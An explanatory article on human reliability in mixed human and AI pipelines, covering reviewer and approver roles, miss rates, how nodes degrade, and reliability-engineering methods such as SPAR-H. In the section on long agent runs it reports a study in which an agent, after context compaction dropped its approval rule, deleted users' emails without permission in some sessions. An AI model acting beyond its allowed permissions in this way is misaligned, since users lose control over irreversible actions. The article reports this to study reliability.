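# Human reliability in mixed human and AI pipelines: when the person in the loop becomes the source of failure

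## What a mixed pipeline is and what people do in it

A *pipeline* is a chain of steps, called *nodes*, that each take an input, do something to it and pass the result on. In a mixed pipeline, some nodes are software, often an AI model. Others are *human nodes*, where the work is done by a person, such as a clerk who types in a form, a radiologist who confirms a finding or an engineer who lets a proposed change go live.

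Research on dividing work between people and machines is much older than today's AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI systems by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. Machines now do a larger share of the work. Many pipelines contain an *AI agent*, a model that plans its own steps and uses tools such as a browser or a company database until it finishes the task or needs a person.

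Calling a person a node leaves out a good deal about people, but it lets a designer ask how often a clerk fails and what happens next, as an engineer would ask about a pump. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of long tasks run by large language models (LLMs), and lists a human operation beside a tool call or a model call as one kind of step. It borrows a distinction from older work on dependable computing between a fault, an error and a failure. A fault causes an error, an error is a deviation in the state of the system, and a failure is a breach of what the service should deliver. If a clerk swaps two digits and the wrong amount is paid three days later, the slip is the fault, the wrong amount in the record is the error, and the overpayment is the failure. Once the clerk has made the slip, the overpayment can be prevented only during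 those three days.

### The jobs people hold

The simplest human job is entering data. Someone copies an amount from an invoice, picks a code from a menu or describes an accident in a text box, and the typical error is a wrong or missing entry. Engineers express the frequency of these errors as a *human error probability* (HEP), the number of errors a person makes on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error. A wrong entry rarely looks wrong because it is a well-formed number in the right field, and a model that reasons correctly from it will still reach a wrong result.

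Labelling means assigning items to categories so that a model can learn from the labels or a team can test a model against them. The typical error is a wrong label, though often people cannot agree on which label is right. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), three annotators sorted survey answers by industry. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.636, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most disputes concerned systems that fitted two categories, such as finance and corporate services, and a fourth annotator settled the cases without a consensus. Kappa does not measure whether labels are correct, because annotators can agree on a wrong one. A wrong label can also do more damage than a wrong entry, because it may enter a training or test set that affects thousands of later decisions.

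A *reviewer* checks another node's output before it takes effect. Reviewers sometimes miss a wrong output, and sometimes reject a correct one or spoil it by editing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites research on both kinds of error and warns that human oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases.

Reviewing requires only a judgement, while approving also carries the authority to release the payment or put the code live. The typical error is approving something that should have been refused. People often review and approve in a single click, but the two are separate, and a manager may approve a file because a colleague reviewed it, without opening it. An approver may also lack the time, information or standing to refuse. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control, because the person is responsible for the harm but has no means of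 preventing it.

A person who monitors watches a running process and acts only when something looks wrong. The typical error is acting late or not at all, and the opposite error is interfering needlessly. Gaube and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which is observing against some standard, from intervening, which may mean correcting an output, halting the process or escalating the case. To intervene, the person must understand that action is due and have the controls to take it, so someone watching the screen can still fail if there is no working stop button.

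The last job is taking over when the system stops or reaches the limit of what it can do. The person needs to know what the system was doing and the current state of the work. Without that knowledge, their first action is late, wrong or never taken. Taking control of an automated vehicle is urgent, but some takeovers leave time to think. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files travel expenses, finds that a hotel bill exceeds a nightly cap it did not know about, and pauses to ask the employee whether it should fetch the company's expense policy.

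These jobs can also be layered, so that a person who reviews the AI's output has their own work reviewed by someone else. In a brain-scan example from Gaube and colleagues, an emergency clinician or radiologist reads the regions that an AI tool has highlighted and decides on treatment. A senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance.

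### Approving each item and stepping in on exceptions

Approving and monitoring differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. If every item needs approval, work piles up when the approver is absent, and somebody complains. A monitor steps in only on exceptions, so when the monitor is absent, nobody notices and the errors go out with the rest of the work. The danger with approval is that the person keeps approving items without looking at them.

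People in industry call the two arrangements human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, described both in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person signs off on any transaction that an agent initiates. In a human-on-the-loop system, agents decide alone and the system flags unusual transactions for a person, sometimes because a second agent has inspected the first agent's work. Cognizant is introducing more human-on-the-loop systems as its trust in the agents grows. This is the company's account of its own practice, and it includes no error rates.

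Job titles are a poor guide to which arrangement is in place. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the scheme, the approver has to step in only when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve alone. Pan and colleagues' questionnaire instead defines an approver as a user who approves the solutions the system generates. One approver may thus see every item and another only one in a hundred, so when a product is said to have "human approval", it helps to ask which items reach the human.

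Item-by-item approval is also hard to sustain. Anthropic acknowledges that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out the repeated requests for permission. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore offers a mode in which the user makes one considered decision instead of many hasty ones, by editing and approving a whole plan at the start. The user can still interrupt while the agent carries out the plan. Because the plan shows only what the agent intends to do, the user has to monitor the work to catch mistakes in carrying it out.

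Users drift the same way without any change of mode. According to Anthropic's usage figures, reported by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports that reading, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. But the figures don't measure how many errors the experienced users let pass.

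Working by exceptions also raises the problem of how to select them. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a second model as a judge, which scores its confidence in each response. The system sends low-confidence responses to experts, along with a random sample of high-confidence ones. The random sample is easy to cut when money is short. Without it, bad responses that the judge scores with high confidence never reach a person, so even careful reviewers can't catch them.

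### How far deployed systems rely on people

Pan and colleagues report that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. They interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey, open from July to October 2025, of 306 people who build agents. They kept the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot phase. Every question was optional, so the 68% represents about 41 of 60 answers, and the 74% represents 23 of 31.

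The wording of the questions also affects what the figures mean. For the step count, respondents reported how many steps can run until the system requires user input, which may be a check or a fresh instruction. For evaluation, they ticked every method that gave them confidence in the quality of the output. The human methods on the list included expert review, manual checking of citations, crowdsourced ratings and deliberate attempts to break the system. The 74% is therefore the share that used at least one human method, during development or in live use, not the share with a reviewer in the live pipeline. Many also used other methods, with 52% using a model as judge and 42% using rule-based checks. The claim that human evaluation comes *first* is the authors' interpretation.

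In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the agent follows a workflow that people set in advance. In live use, experts often make the final decision. For example, an agent proposes a repair to a computer system, and an engineer carries it out. The teams deliberately limit autonomy to keep their agents controllable and reliable. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams may also rely on human evaluation because many real-world tasks are hard to verify. A coding agent can compile its program and run the tests, but an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval gets no such feedback, and its mistakes show up only later, as financial losses or delays for patients.

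Of the practitioners with deployed agents, 72% named fewer hours of human work as a reason for building them, and only 12% named lower risk. The goal of saving staff time is in some tension with the need for staff time to keep these systems reliable.

The sample leans towards the authors' professional networks, most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas, and the field changes quickly. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. The study is convincing evidence that builders of agents rely heavily on human checks, but it does not measure how many wrong outputs those checks catch.

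### Two error rates, and steps in series

Two rates measure how well a reviewer checks outputs. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or spoils. A single accuracy score obscures both. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer has a miss rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 2%. The reviewer catches 14 of the wrong outputs and lets 6 through, but also rejects or spoils about 20 of the 980 correct ones. The reviewer is therefore right 97.4% of the time, while one who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time. Whether the first reviewer is worth having depends on how much harm a miss does and on whether anyone rechecks the rejected items.

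A pipeline has many nodes, and where each of them has to work, their chances of success multiply. If node *i* fails with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability that something goes wrong somewhere is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*).

Ten nodes that each fail once in a hundred times give a bad result in 9.6% of cases, and twenty such nodes in 18.2%.

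Adding independent reviewers reduces missed errors but increases false rejections. A wrong output gets past two reviewers only if both miss it, so their miss rates multiply when they work independently. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors together miss 4%, and a third with the same miss rate brings that down to 0.8%. But if either of two reviewers can reject an item, and each wrongly rejects 2% of good work, together they reject nearly 4% of it.

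All of this gain depends on the nodes failing independently. Two reviewers who read the same misleading document tend to miss the same error. This is an example of *dependence*, the degree to which one node's failure makes the next node's failure more likely. A reviewer may also follow the machine instead of searching for evidence, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

Before an error reaches the next check, later nodes may accept it as input and build on it, which makes it a *compounding error*. Wang and colleagues traced this in 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The original fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures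 rely on annotation by an LLM, and the sample includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice such evidence and recover. It does show that the information needed to catch an error can be present in a pipeline and go unused.

### An illustrative case: 1,000 insurance claims a day

This example and its numbers are invented. An insurer handles 1,000 claims a day. A clerk reads the documents each claimant sends in and records the date, policy number, damage and amount. The clerk records 10 of the 1,000 claims incorrectly.

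An AI model then uses the record to assess whether the policy covers the claim and how much the insurer should pay, and writes a short summary with a recommendation. The model misjudges 50 of the 990 claims that the clerk recorded correctly. For the other 10, it starts from wrong facts, even if its reasoning is sound.

A reviewer sees only the summary, not the claimant's documents or the clerk's record, and either approves payment or sends the claim back. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, lists this as a common flaw of human oversight, the "human in the dark" problem, in which people depend on the system they control for the information they need to control it, and often don't get enough.

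Payments are not checked again after the reviewer approves them. The amount of money paid out wrongly therefore depends on the reviewer's miss rate, which may differ between the clerk's 10 errors and the model's 50.

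## Finding which node can degrade on its own

Error rates measured in January for the reviewer, the clerk and the model may no longer hold in June. A designer therefore needs to know which nodes can get worse even when nobody changes anything. Those nodes need to be measured repeatedly, while one careful test may be enough for the others.

### The fixed-input test

A node can degrade on its own if its error rate can rise as it keeps working, even when its inputs, instructions and version stay fixed. Fixed inputs means the same mix of work at the same difficulty, as if the same claims arrived every week.

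A node can make more errors than usual in a given week for several reasons. *Variation* is random scatter around a stable error rate. *Drift* is a change in the inputs, such as a new kind of claim. *Degradation* is a rise in the error rate on the same inputs. Someone may also have replaced the node with another version.

The claims model misjudges an average of 50 in 990 correctly recorded claims. If errors occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(990 × 0.0505 × 0.9495), or about 6.9, and falls between 36 and 64 on roughly 19 days in 20. A day with 60 errors is unremarkable, but five days that average 60 are unlikely to be chance, because the standard error of a five-day average is only about 3.1. The model may still be no worse than before, since a hailstorm could have brought in damage that it always judged badly. If the model scores as it used to on a rerun of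 old claims, the inputs have drifted; if it scores worse, it has degraded or someone has replaced it.

The literature uses "drift" more loosely. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for an agent's stored knowledge becoming less accurate, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses it for unannounced changes by a model's provider. These problems have different remedies, so it is safer to use "drift" only for changed inputs.

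### Software, frozen models and hosted models

Fixed software does not degrade on its own. A rule that rejects policy numbers with the wrong number of digits will treat the same number the same way in ten years. It will start to make mistakes if the insurer introduces longer numbers, but that is drift rather than degradation. Software that writes to its own store is more likely to degrade. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of databases, which accumulate stale indices.

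A model with frozen weights, meaning that nobody trains it further, also passes, although it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>* for every possible token and draws one at random with probability

*P<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>,

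where the temperature *T* sets how evenly the chances spread. A borderline claim may thus get "pay" in the morning and "refuse" in the afternoon. The scores fluctuate too, because the provider processes each request alongside other people's and may send the next one to a different processor. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks. The probability of each possible next token moved up and down around a stable average, which is variation without degradation.

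A company that rents a model from a provider cannot, on its own, keep the version from changing. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 hosted endpoints (the addresses that receive customers' requests) every hour for more than four months. They looked for shifts in the average probabilities that far exceeded an endpoint's usual variation, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method does not show whether a change made the answers better or worse, or whether the provider altered the model or only the machines running it. It also works only on endpoints that return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap alternative that needs no access to the model itself and was tried on 131 endpoints.

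*Test Before You Deploy* cites a drop from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly between March and June 2023, and describes it as a decline without any version change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study behind the figure compared explicitly different versions. Under the fixed-input test, the change therefore counts as replacement rather than degradation. Replacement may still raise the customer's error rate overnight, so a hosted model needs regular checks even though its weights do not wear out.

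### Agents over a long run

An agent's success rate is lower on longer tasks even if the agent never gets worse during a run, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do across nodes in a pipeline. At 95% per step, an agent completes 81% of four-step tasks and 44% of sixteen-step tasks. The agent degrades only if its success rate per step falls as the run goes on.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested AI agents on artificial tasks with checkable answers. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Seven of the nine models solved every two-step chain, but none solved more than a third of the sixteen-step chains. GPT-4o-mini solved all the four-step chains and 20% of the eight-step ones. Constant reliability per step cannot explain both results, because 20% success at eight steps would imply about 45% at four, not 100%.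 Across all the long runs, accuracy per step averaged 0.58 in the first third of the run and 0.44 in the last.

Compounding error probably explains part of that decline. Mittal found that an agent rarely recovers from a wrong step, so many late steps start from a wrong state. The 95 failed runs annotated by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of them, but no response removed the wrong state. A cleaner test would give a fresh copy of the agent the late steps with a correct history. Mittal's models are old by 2026 standards, so the levels they reached matter less than the shape of the decline.

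A study of document editing better separates changes in the node from changes in the document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make a series of edits and reverse each one, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and merging it again, then compared the result with the original. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. After 100, GPT 5.4 had preserved less than 60%. Every edit ran in a fresh session, so the document got worse even though the model making the edits had not changed. Rare large failures accounted for about 80% of the loss, so a sample of a few edits can look almost perfect.

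Long runs can also collapse suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a loop and rarely recovered. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the breakdowns showed no clear link to how full that window was.

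When the context window nears its limit, many systems replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for the user's approval before acting. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a neutral prompt to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. Repeating the rule reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. The user had changed neither the instruction nor the model, so this agent fails the fixed-input test.

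The effect is less clear in ordinary use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding sessions, in which agents broke 7 of 24 rules that a summary had dropped and 26 of 137 that it had kept. Chance could explain the difference. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one data-analysis benchmark by 6.4 points, while a group of weaker agents fell into long repetitive runs more often, 23% of the time instead of 11%. Because the effect varies, a designer has to test each agent with the summariser it will use.

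### Agents that keep a memory

Some agents store notes between sessions and rewrite them as they gain experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, came close to running the fixed-input test on such agents, using puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from examples. They took 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory and kept the puzzles and the model's weights fixed. The model's average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting its notes.

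Four other models, each with full control over its own notes, also declined after a period of improvement:

| Model | Without memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still ended up performing better than it would have without notes, so a memory can decline from its peak and still be useful. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to rewriting, because notes written in one pass over the same experience worked better than notes revised batch by batch. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) likewise reports that an agent performs consistently when its memory is frozen. The content of the notes also matters. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made every model use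 its tools worse, while neutral memories had little effect.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory designs over simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions. By session 50, Claude Haiku 5.5 had lost 88% of the facts with a design that repeatedly rewrites its store, but only 1% with notes it managed itself. The same model can thus decline badly or hardly at all, depending on its memory design. With a design that kept the whole history, the agent still became less accurate as similar entries accumulated, and it increasingly gave another person's value in a well-formed reply. The prompt discouraged the agent from declining to answer, so the test may overstate how often such failures occur without any visible sign.

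These controlled tests use invented histories, so they do not give a rate of decline for a working office. *Agent Drift* (2026) does not give one either, because its figure of 73 interactions before decline begins comes from a simulation.

### Whether only people degrade by themselves

In the opinion piece *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, Bhasker (2026) argues that errors in fully automated systems are systematic and traceable, and that people at critical points make those errors unpredictable and hard to audit. A stronger version of this view is that the human node is the only one that degrades on its own.

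An insurance claims reviewer's miss rate can rise over a year even if the mix of claims, the guidelines and the screen stay the same, because her attention, her trust in the machine and her practice at judging claims all change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews decades of research, links long use of automation to lower vigilance, over-reliance and skill loss. The insurer cannot restore the reviewer to an earlier state, as it can with the model. To retest her, it also has to find new claims of equal difficulty, because she may remember the old ones.

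But agents that rewrite their notes or summarise their instructions fail the same test, and a provider can change a model without telling anyone. Bhasker concedes that AI systems change over time. Their errors can also be hard to trace. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists fabricated answers, sensitivity to small changes in wording and misstated confidence among the ways language models are unreliable, and adds that these failures remain hard to characterise scientifically.

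People can also improve without any change to their instructions. A tired reviewer may recover overnight, and one who notices that a garage pads its invoices can start checking that garage's claims. A frozen model that misses the padding will keep missing it. In Anthropic's usage figures, experienced users of its coding agent approved less but interrupted more, which is at least consistent with learning what to check.

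As worded, the claim is false. A node fails the test if it carries something over from one item to the next. A model that starts each item afresh carries nothing over, and an agent carries over whatever its designer lets it keep. A person always carries something over, and the designer cannot copy it, inspect it or restore an earlier state. Restoring an agent has limits too, though. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

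### How an AI node changes the person who checks it

Some of a reviewer's decline comes from improvements to the node before hers. Of the 1,000 claims she sees each day, 60 are wrong. If a better model made 5 errors a day instead of 50, only 15 would be wrong. She would get a quarter of the practice at spotting errors and have more reason to expect the next claim to be correct. Two-thirds of the errors she is supposed to catch would then be the clerk's 10, which she can't see from the summary. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

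A busier model leaves the reviewer less time for each claim. If she covers 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each, and if the model's speed lets the insurer double the volume, she has about 14. People under such pressure look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn of a loop in which poor oversight feeds back into the training of later models.

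A better or faster model changes the reviewer's inputs, so the first effect is drift. The insurer can test whether the upgrade has also made her worse at the job by giving her claims like those she handled before it, at the old pace. If she now misses more than she did then, she has degraded. Mitchell and colleagues build their case from earlier studies and users' own accounts, and do not measure a reviewer's miss rate before and after an upgrade. The mechanism is plausible, but its size in any given pipeline is unknown without such a measurement.

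### The node types compared

| Node | Can it degrade with inputs, instructions and version fixed? | Cause of decline | Time scale | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed software | No, unless it builds up stored data | Changed inputs or stale data | When the inputs change; slowly for stored data | Errors cluster in new kinds of case |
| Frozen model, fresh session each time | No | Changed inputs | When the inputs change | Live errors rise, while scores on old cases hold |
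| Hosted model | No, but the customer cannot fix the version | Changes by the provider | Sudden | Scores on old cases shift, often without notice |
| Agent in one long run | Yes | Dropped instructions, loops, reuse of its own errors | Within a run | Repeated actions or broken rules; sometimes none |
| Agent with a rewritten memory | Yes, depending on the design | Lost, outdated or confused notes | Tens to hundreds of sessions | Often none, because wrong replies look normal |
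| Human reviewer | Yes, but can also improve | Changes in attention, trust and practice, partly caused by the AI | Hours to months | Faster approvals and fewer rejections, which a better model also produces |

In the claims pipeline, the clerk and the reviewer can degrade on their own, but the model cannot as long as the insurer runs a fixed version and carries nothing over from one claim to the next. If the insurer lets the model keep notes on how staff settled past claims, it can degrade too and needs the same repeated testing as the people.

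Suppose the model's errors then rise from 50 a day to 70 and stay there. The insurer reruns the model on 990 old claims with known answers. If it gets about 50 wrong, as before, the new claims are harder. If it gets about 70 wrong, the insurer clears the notes and runs the same claims again. If errors fall back to about 50, that suggests the notes were the cause. If they stay at about 70, that suggests a change by the provider.

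The reviewer's figures are harder to interpret. If she used to send back 40 claims a day and now sends back 30, the model may have improved or she may be missing more errors. To tell which, the insurer has to mix into her work some claims whose correct answers it already knows.

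## Estimating a human operator's error rate with reliability engineering

An insurer may want to know a reviewer's miss rate before testing her on any claims, for instance because the pipeline hasn't been built yet. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with operators, who must be ready for accidents that have never happened. They use *human reliability analysis* (HRA), a family of methods that use a description of the task and the working conditions to estimate how often a person will fail.

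### From weapons to reactors

Human reliability analysis (HRA) grew out of weapons work. By 1962, Alan Swain of Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was breaking down jobs in weapon systems into tasks, and in 1963 he published a method for analysing the reliability of the people who did them. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, brought operator error probabilities into an assessment of accident risk at US nuclear power plants. Swain and Guttmann (1980) expanded that work into the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, date the field from the handbook's final edition in 1983, although it began about twenty years earlier.

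Early analysts treated the operator as a component with some probability of failure, much like a microchip or a load-bearing part, according to the critical review *Human Reliability Analysis* (Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues, 2009). These analysts separated errors of omission, where the operator fails to respond to an event, from errors of commission, where the operator does something unintended.

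The simplification was attractive because it let engineers put human and equipment failures into one calculation. If a pump fails once in a thousand demands and an operator once in a hundred, an engineer can see that the operator is the bigger problem.

### The steps of an analysis

In Swain and Guttmann's procedure, the analyst first describes the system's purpose, the workplace and the staff, and then breaks each job into tasks. The insurer's clerk, for example, has to open the claimant's documents and fill in four fields. For each task, the analyst lists what can go wrong. The clerk may skip a field, copy a figure wrongly, or copy a figure from the wrong document.

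The analyst then assigns an HEP to each error, using records, experiments or expert judgement. The HEP depends on what counts as an opportunity for error. The clerk gets 10 claims in 1,000 wrong, which is an HEP of 1% per claim. Each claim has four fields, so if no claim contains more than one error, the HEP per field is 0.25%. Applying a published figure for a single entry to a whole claim will therefore underestimate the error rate.

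Next, the analyst adjusts the HEP for *performance shaping factors*, conditions such as time pressure or a bad screen that make errors more or less likely. The analyst also accounts for *recovery*, the chance that someone notices an error and corrects it before it does harm. If the clerk really mistypes 15 claims a day but corrects 5 of them on rereading, the HEP is 1.5% before recovery and 1% after.

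The analyst then puts the results into a diagram. An *event tree* starts from an initial event and branches into success and failure at each later step, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. A *fault tree* starts from the unwanted outcome and works back through its causes. For the insurer to make a wrong payment, either the clerk's record or the model's judgement must be wrong, and the reviewer must approve the claim. Of the 1,000 claims, 60 reach her with an error. If she misses 30% of them, the insurer makes 18 wrong payments a day. A more careful analyst would give the clerk's errors their own branch, because the reviewer cannot see them. If she misses all 10 of the clerk's errors and 30% of the model's 50, the total is 25 wrong payments a day.

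Swain and Guttmann's last steps are to propose changes to the system and then repeat the analysis on the changed version.

### SPAR-H

THERP takes considerable training to use, so researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed a simpler method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They released it in 1995 and later named it SPAR-H. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman et al., 2005) describes the current version. The analyst decides whether the work involves diagnosis, action or both, then multiplies a base error rate by factors for the working conditions, instead of looking up the task in long tables as in THERP.

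The base error rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), diagnosis covers all mental work, from making sense of a complicated situation to deciding to act, and action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button. The guidance advises analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out. For the claims reviewer, judging the claim is diagnosis and clicking "approve" or "send back" is action.

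The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors. Normal conditions have a multiplier of 1. For other conditions at a plant running at full power, Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list these values from the 2005 version:

| Factor | Worse than normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: HEP = 1; barely adequate: ×10 | Extra: ×0.1; expansive: ×0.01 |
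| Stress | Extreme: ×5; high: ×2 | None |
| Complexity | High: ×5; moderate: ×2 | Obvious diagnosis: ×0.1 (diagnosis only) |
| Experience and training | Low: ×10 for diagnosis, ×3 for action | High: ×0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: ×50; incomplete: ×20; poor: ×5 | Organised by symptom: ×0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Interface | Missing or misleading: ×50; poor: ×10 | Good: ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: HEP = 1; degraded: ×5 | None |
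| Work processes | Poor: ×2 for diagnosis, ×5 for action | Good: ×0.8 for diagnosis, ×0.5 for action |

Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to leave a factor at normal unless they know enough to judge it and it significantly affects the chance of failure.

If *N* is the base rate and *P* the product of the multipliers, the HEP is normally *N*·*P*. Under bad enough conditions, that product exceeds 1, which no probability can do. When three or more factors are worse than normal, the analyst therefore uses a corrected formula:

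HEP = *N*·*P* / (*N*·(*P* − 1) + 1).

The denominator equals *N*·*P* + (1 − *N*), so the formula multiplies the odds of an error by *P*. The odds are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error, and they can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1.

Suppose that a reviewer has barely adequate time (×10), moderately complex claims (×2) and a poor interface (×10). *P* is then 200, and plain multiplication would give an impossible HEP of 2. The corrected formula gives

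HEP = (0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67.

The odds of an error rise from 1:99 to 200:99, or about two to one in favour of an error. The analyst then adds the HEP for the action, but it is only 0.001 and barely changes the result. An insurer that accepted this figure would expect the reviewer to miss about 40 of the day's 60 wrong claims.

The three-factor rule can give an easier task a higher estimated error rate. If the claims become simpler, so that complexity is normal, only two factors are worse than normal and the correction no longer applies. *P* falls to 100 and *N*·*P* is exactly 1, which means certain failure. The corrected formula gives 0.50 for the same task, and all SPAR-H figures from here on use it.

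The categories are also coarse. Whaley and colleagues rate available time against the time the task requires. A reviewer who has 29 seconds for each claim and needs all of them has barely adequate time, and her HEP is 0.67. If she needs only 25, her small margin counts as normal and her HEP drops to 0.17. Whaley and colleagues warn against overly precise estimates that tip a rating across such a threshold, but fixed categories always have thresholds. A diagnosis with the best rating on every factor would come out at one error in a million before the last step of the procedure, which applies a lower limit to the HEP.

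Boring and Blackman traced the multipliers to their sources. The base rate for diagnosis is THERP's median for control-room staff who have 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. THERP's figure for 20 minutes is 0.1, which is why the penalty for barely adequate time is tenfold. The penalty for moderate complexity comes from the difference between responding to three simultaneous alarms and four, and the penalty for a poor interface comes from operating valves with unclear labels. Of the three multipliers in the example, therefore, only the one for time comes from diagnosis. The developers took the other two from actions and applied them to diagnosis as well.

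### What IDHEAS-ECA changes

An HEP of 0.67 does not tell a designer which part of the reviewer's work fails. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, divides the work into five functions. In the claims pipeline, they would look like this:

- *Detection*: the reviewer notices that the amount is unusually high.
- *Understanding*: she works out that the policy does not cover that kind of damage.
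- *Decision-making*: she decides to send the claim back.
- *Action execution*: she clicks the right button and enters the reason.
- *Interteam coordination*: the department that receives the claim understands the reason and corrects the record.

Each function has its own *cognitive failure mode*, and a failure in any one function can make the whole task fail. Knowing which function failed helps a designer choose a remedy. If the reviewer misses the clerk's errors because the original documents are not on her screen, the failure is in detection, and training her on policy terms will not help.

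IDHEAS-ECA has 20 performance-influencing factors, the NRC's name for performance shaping factors. Three of them set the base error probabilities: how familiar the scenario is, whether the information is available and reliable, and how complex the task is. The other 17, including noise, staffing, training and interruptions, act as weights.

The method also takes time out of the list of multipliers. The analyst estimates *P<sub>c</sub>*, the probability that one of the cognitive functions fails, and separately *P<sub>t</sub>*, the probability that the task needs more time than the person has. The overall result is

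HEP = 1 − (1 − *P<sub>c</sub>*)(1 − *P<sub>t</sub>*).

Suppose a proper check takes the reviewer 25 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, and she has 29 seconds per claim. If her times follow a normal distribution, about 31% of claims need more time than she has. With a *P<sub>c</sub>* of 5%, the HEP is 1 − 0.95 × 0.69, or about 34%. A SPAR-H analyst who looked only at the average would rate her available time as normal.

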